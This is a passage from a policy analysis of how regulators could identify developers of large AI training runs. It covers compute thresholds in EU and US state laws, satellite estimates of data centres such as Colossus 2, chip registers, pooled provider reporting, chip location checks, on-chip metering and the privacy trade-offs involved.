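The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace this spending test with the revenue test, partly to match California (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Under the earlier version, the start-up in the example would have been a large developer as soon as it had spent more than $100 million on that computing.

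A spending test has its own weakness, because the price of computing changes. At $2 per GPU-hour, any run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost more than $100 million. If the price fell below about $1.25, the same run could cost less than $100 million, and the test might no longer cover its developer.

The earlier version also covered models built by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The threshold was $5 million in computing costs, which would buy about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the same price and utilisation. The final Act omits this provision, so a company that builds only small distilled models is not covered.

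Tests of a model's abilities are closest to measuring what safety regulators care about. If officials fear that a model could help with cyberattacks, they can measure how well it finds flaws in software. Bommasani and colleagues consider such tests promising but doubt that current ones are reliable enough to decide who has legal duties. The tests are also of little use for finding developers, because officials can't test a model until someone hands it over or releases it. The EU avoids much of this difficulty by using compute to find most models early and keeping ability and number of users as reasons to add others later.

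### Which authority would learn the name

Suppose four developers offer their models in the EU and all three states, and none of the models is a modified version of somebody else's. The table's last column shows what would have happened under the lapsed federal order.

| Training run | European Commission | California, New York and Illinois | Commerce Department, under the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
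| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if it asks or designates the model | No filing | No filing |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by notification | No filing | No filing |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | Yes, by notification | Yes, from registration or risk summaries | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue below $500 million | Yes, by notification | Only from the published model report or after an incident | Yes |

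No authority would receive a routine filing about the run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act would still require the developer to publish a training-data summary that includes the names of the company and the model but not the amount of compute.

The run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is about the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Only the Commission would learn about it, even if an American company had trained the model in California and sold it mostly to Americans. If the company did not offer the model in Europe, none of these laws would require it to tell anyone about the run.

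The order in which officials learned who was training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would depend on the company's plans. The European Commission would probably learn first, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. A large developer doing part of the work in New York would also have to be registered there during training. If all the work were done elsewhere, New York's requirement would apply only once the company deployed or operated the model in the state.

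An outsider checking whether each developer should have filed would have more trouble with the larger runs. As an earlier section showed, an estimate based only on hardware and hours is conclusive only if it differs from a threshold by a factor of about three. An estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP is just far enough below the EU's threshold, and 4 × 10^25 is safely above it. But the states' threshold is only two and a half times 4 × 10^25, and 2 × 10^26 is only twice that threshold. If New York's register included the second developer or omitted the third, the outsider could not tell from the hardware records alone whether either had made a mistake.

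## What the records miss and how to check them

A developer that trains large models in its own data centre can misreport its FLOP total, or report nothing, and no outside supplier will have records that contradict it. The data centre itself is harder to hide, because it needs planning permission, huge amounts of electricity and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

### Estimating a cluster from its cooling equipment

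Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use this evidence to maintain a public database of AI data centres. They learn of most sites from company announcements and the news, then search satellite images of the area for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, since a warehouse is unlikely to have all three. They also check local permit files, where operators usually have to declare the number and power of their diesel generators because these pollute the air.

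Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of "IT power", the power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), using a model it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

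The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power. If no document names the chips, they assume the site uses the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

Epoch AI reports that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, but the researchers had tuned the model on those cases, so it may do worse on new sites. They once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, given its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center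 Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not detail how to analyse the images, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

### Colossus 2 and its three users

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much this method can establish. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, owns it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 946 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 1.11 million H100s. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, behind a 1,037 MW site at New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share.

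Much of the estimate for Colossus 2 comes from the company itself. SpaceX described the site in an S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing lists two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Together they need about 830 MW for their servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment:

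830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

The researchers then checked whether the company had completed the expansion. By June 2026, they could see enough cooling equipment for about 850 MW of IT power and enough electricity supply for about 900 MW. Those figures are 10% and 5% below 946 MW, so the images support the filing. However, the exact number of processors comes only from the company. A private company that is not selling shares has no such filing to check.

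At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the time could be anywhere from two to four days. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve the time.

This precision does little to identify a training run. In 90 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for one run of that size or 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP. It could also be used for the whole period to answer questions from the public. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor as users, but does not say how much of the computing each one uses. Deals between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret, so in other cases the researchers cannot name the user.

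Images also show a site's power capacity rather than its actual use, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity. Meter readings from the electricity company would give a more precise figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training.

A published compute figure for a model would help an investigator connect the model to a site. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP described earlier stops in mid-2025, so it has no figures for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI says its main database covers more than 3,200 systems, and an investigator can look there for newer estimates. Satellite images cannot supply the missing figures because they don't show how much of a site one company used, for how long, or for which model.

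The database is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. It generally includes US sites only if they will reach about 100 MW. At the 2.15 kilowatts per processor implied by the Colossus 2 figures, 100 MW would support about 46,500 Nvidia B200s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days at 35% utilisation. A site just too small for the database could therefore still train a model above the US states' threshold.

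Someone who works at the site may know things that the images don't show. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. At the time of that report, the bill had passed the Senate but still needed the House's approval. It covers illegal chip exports, so it would not reward an employee for revealing an unreported training run on lawfully purchased chips.

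### Compute spent when people use the model

A training total leaves out most of the computing done after a model's release. This omission matters because a model can often give better answers if it spends longer on them, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning or making many attempts and choosing the best.

A model can use far more compute when it makes many long attempts at a question than when it gives one short answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward pass. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it instead makes 20 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much. Answering fifty million questions this way would take 10^25 FLOP, as much as a training run at the EU's threshold.

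Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that compute thresholds miss ability gained by spending more compute on each answer. In his hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model spends more compute on each answer. He describes the EU AI Act and the lapsed US order as "silent" on inference. That is slightly too strong for the EU, because the European Commission's total includes the generation of non-public synthetic training data, which is inference.

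Providers' logs can show how much inference an account pays for, but the company that runs a model may not have trained it. The logs are therefore better evidence of who has access to a powerful system than of who built it.

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models, and judged that 15 of them already have a technical basis in commercial products, but this assumes the operator cooperates. He rated none of the 20 as adequate against a well-resourced state running its own system. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

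### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Better algorithms or distillation can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests.

Suppose a developer uses a large model with 400 billion parameters active per token to generate a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a 10-billion-parameter model on the text, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An investigator who saw only the jobs that trained the small model would miss 93% of the compute. If the text was not public, the Commission's rules would count both steps, for a total of about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model would then be above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, even though its own training run was below it.

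The jobs that generated the text might be on the same account, in which case the investigator could add their compute to the total. If another company's model generated the text, the compute would be in that company's records. Invoices would show that the developer bought a great many answers, but the investigator would need the model's size to estimate the number of operations behind them, and the seller may not have disclosed it.

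Estimates based on test scores can also mislead, because an unusually efficient model can score as well as one trained with far more compute. An analyst could then overestimate the efficient model's training compute and look for a much larger cluster than the developer used.

These efficiency gains make compute thresholds less useful for finding capable models, but they have less effect on finding the largest training runs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect the biggest technology companies to stay ahead, partly because they have more chips and can quickly adopt efficient methods that others invent. A search for large clusters will therefore probably keep finding the developers of the most advanced models, while missing a growing number of developers whose models are only slightly behind.

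### Clusters in countries that share nothing

Researchers can use satellite images to study a data centre without the host country's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, that houses Huawei's Ascend chips. To judge which buildings were running, the researchers looked for spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They combined the images with local government notices and company statements, and estimated that the site had 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

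That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but still a lot for a single training run. If all the chips could work together at 35% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days using 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate is less certain than the one for Colossus 2, because no share-sale filing lists the chips. It assumes that 76% of the racks are full, a figure reported for the whole development area around the site. Epoch AI names Huawei as the owner of the chips and lists no users.

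Infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by the heat it gives off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this as a possible check on an international agreement, but notes that power and heat alone do not distinguish AI training from weather forecasting or other heavy computing.

Trade records help to estimate how many chips a country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs and production data to work out where AI chips have gone. Smuggling makes such estimates less reliable. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country, relabel them and ship them to China. Customs data could therefore place the chips in the wrong country. He says some shipments contain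 10,000 GPUs. That many H100s could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, well over the EU's threshold.

Even a public announcement can leave it unclear how much of a model's training ran on a particular company's chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend systems would support it, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had been used for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that Huawei did not say which stage of training used its chips. They might have done most of the computing or only some fine-tuning at the end, so the announcement does not show that a large Huawei cluster trained the model.

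ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar. Such a scheme could reveal Chinese customers of foreign data centres, but it would not give American officials access to Huawei's logs in Inner Mongolia. They would still depend on images, trade data and intelligence for sites like Horinger.

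### Registers of data centres and chips

Governments that want better information could require owners to register large clusters. The lapsed US order did this briefly, and the EU already collects energy reports from large sites. Singapore plans to require a licence for any data centre that uses at least 3 MW for its computing equipment, according to Singapore Law Watch. Three megawatts can power about 1,400 B200s, which could perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation. The threshold would therefore cover almost any single site capable of a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. However, the licence would identify the building's operator, who may know little about what its tenants run.

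Malaysia is planning a register of data centres and their chips. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they bring into the country (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). They would also have to disclose their electricity consumption, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

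Officials could compare an operator's chip imports with its site's power use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives an H100's rated power as 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw 7 MW at full load, before counting the rest of the servers. If an operator imported that many chips and its site had still never drawn more than 2 MW a year later, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else. The minister has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres to import GPUs legally and then smuggle them abroad.

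Power use is much less reliable for counting chips. The same 7 MW could supply 7,000 B200s, which have about 60% more total processing performance than 10,000 H100s. Chips rarely draw exactly their rated power, and operators may wait months to install new ones. Estimates based on a site's declared capacity instead of its meter readings would be worse, because Malaysian data centres use only about half the capacity they declare, according to EdgeProp, a Malaysian property news site. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would need physical inspections or a way to track individual chips. Johari did not say whether operators would have to list models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors would visit.

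The Malaysian register would also leave out any GPU that is not subject to US export controls, so even a large data centre would have none to declare if it used only other chips. The ministry does not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware reports that operators will have to identify their largest cloud customers, which would make the register much more useful for finding out who uses a cluster.

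### Pooling reports from several providers

When a developer spreads its work over several providers or sites, no single provider sees all of it. Kryś and colleagues conclude that this will be difficult to detect unless providers share information.

Under the usual proposal, each provider would send an official body the verified identities of its large customers and the chip-hours they have used. The body would add up the chip-hours for each corporate group and ask questions when a total approached a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version by Egan and Heim in which providers set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at customers' code or data. According to the paper, the identity checks are technically simple for one provider, and the difficult part is coordination between providers.

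Pooled reporting of this kind is still a proposal. The November 2026 US rule on remote access adds up the capacity of linked data centres, but only to decide whether a restricted company's access requires a licence. A wider scheme would need ownership checks, common rules for converting hours on different chips into FLOP, and cooperation from foreign governments, since a provider abroad may have no duty to report. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to address the problem.

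The scheme would cost smaller providers proportionately more, because they have fewer staff to check customers and prepare reports. It would also not cover developers that use only their own machines, unless owners of large clusters had to report on the same terms as cloud companies.

### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could supply evidence that does not depend on its owner's honesty. The simplest proposal is to verify a chip's approximate location. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, which modern GPUs can produce, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply proves much less, since network delays could also have caused it. According to Transformer, this method is already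 in commercial use for other purposes, and researchers have demonstrated it for AI security on H100s.

The US Congress may soon require something similar. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to introduce location checks for advanced AI chips, and manufacturers would have to report credible information about smuggling (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In early December 2026, the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

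Location checks would improve estimates of how many chips each country has, but they would not show who was using a chip or what it was computing. A developer training a model in a permitted country would pass every check.

A more ambitious idea is for the chip to keep a tamper-resistant count of the operations it performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** Reusing the H100's own performance counters would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not for resisting an owner who wants to falsify them.
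- **A separate processor.** A second processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has yet measured how much this would slow the chip down.
- **Many small security blocks.** Up to 10,000 tiny circuits would be spread across the chip, each of which allows a limited amount of computing before it needs a new authorisation. They would take up less than 1% of an H100.

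None of these designs exists as a working system for reporting compute to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If work began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would have no meter, and many of them could still train large models.

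A count of operations would not be enough to identify a training run in any case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports two findings from a game-theoretic study by RAND, a US research institute. The share of multiply-and-add operations among a program's instructions helps to distinguish AI from other work, and customer checks depend on information about users' identity and intentions rather than on a compute threshold. A meter that reported only total FLOP would provide neither kind of information. Officials could use it to check whether a developer's declared figure was plausible, or to detect a large amount of undeclared computing, but they would still have to establish what the computing was for.

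The table shows how far each remedy had progressed by early December 2026.

| Remedy | What it records | Status | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and permit tracking | Site, power, approximate number of chips | In use | Individual runs, and often the users |
| Registers of data centres | Operator, location, power | EU energy reports in use; Singapore's licence planned | What the computers are doing |
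| Register of chip imports | Number of GPUs, electricity use | Announced in Malaysia | Chips outside US export controls |
| Pooled provider reports | Chip-hours per customer across providers | Proposed | Developers' own machines, unless owners also report |
| Location checks | A chip's approximate location | Demonstrated; US bill pending | Users and purpose |
| Metering on the chip | Operations performed | Designs only | Purpose, and all older chips |

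### Secrecy, privacy and surveillance

Businesses object that these records would expose trade secrets. How much computing a company buys, and when, can reveal that it is about to train a new model. In Malaysia, most data centre operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an MBSB Research analyst quoted in The Straits Times. He adds that companies that only provide space and power for other firms' computers may not know who uses those computers. Tan proposes a secure reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information.

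Such a system would protect companies from their competitors if it stayed secure, but it would also give spies and thieves a single target. Without it, they would have to break into many providers to learn the same things. Collecting less would reduce the damage from a leak. An agency looking for unreported training runs needs the customer's name and a rough monthly total of compute. It doesn't need second-by-second measurements, which the MIT experiments suggest could reveal a model's design.

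The privacy objection is strongest for the compute that people use after a model's release. Ansari notes that monitoring individual questions affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does. Supporters of compute reporting can reply that identifying who trained a model doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. That is a good defence of reports on training, but a weaker defence of extending them to inference, where the useful evidence may include which users asked which questions.

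Hardware controls also raise fears of state surveillance. A government that required chips to report their location or workload would gain a permanent source of information about their owners. Designs that need regular authorisation would also let whoever issues it stop a chip from working. Countries that buy American chips would have particular reason to worry about giving the US government that power.

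One reply is that a chip can record evidence without sending it to anyone. The owner could keep the signed certificates described earlier and hand them over only when the law required it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. It compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. Under that standard, governments would have less reason to demand a remote off-switch, but inspectors would need access to the machines.

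A size limit would also answer part of the surveillance objection. A register of clusters above 3 MW would leave out nearly all machines owned by universities and small companies, and anyone with a few GPUs at home. By contrast, location checks built into every advanced chip would apply equally to the owner of Colossus 2 and to a start-up with eight chips, which could not train a model anywhere near a reporting threshold.
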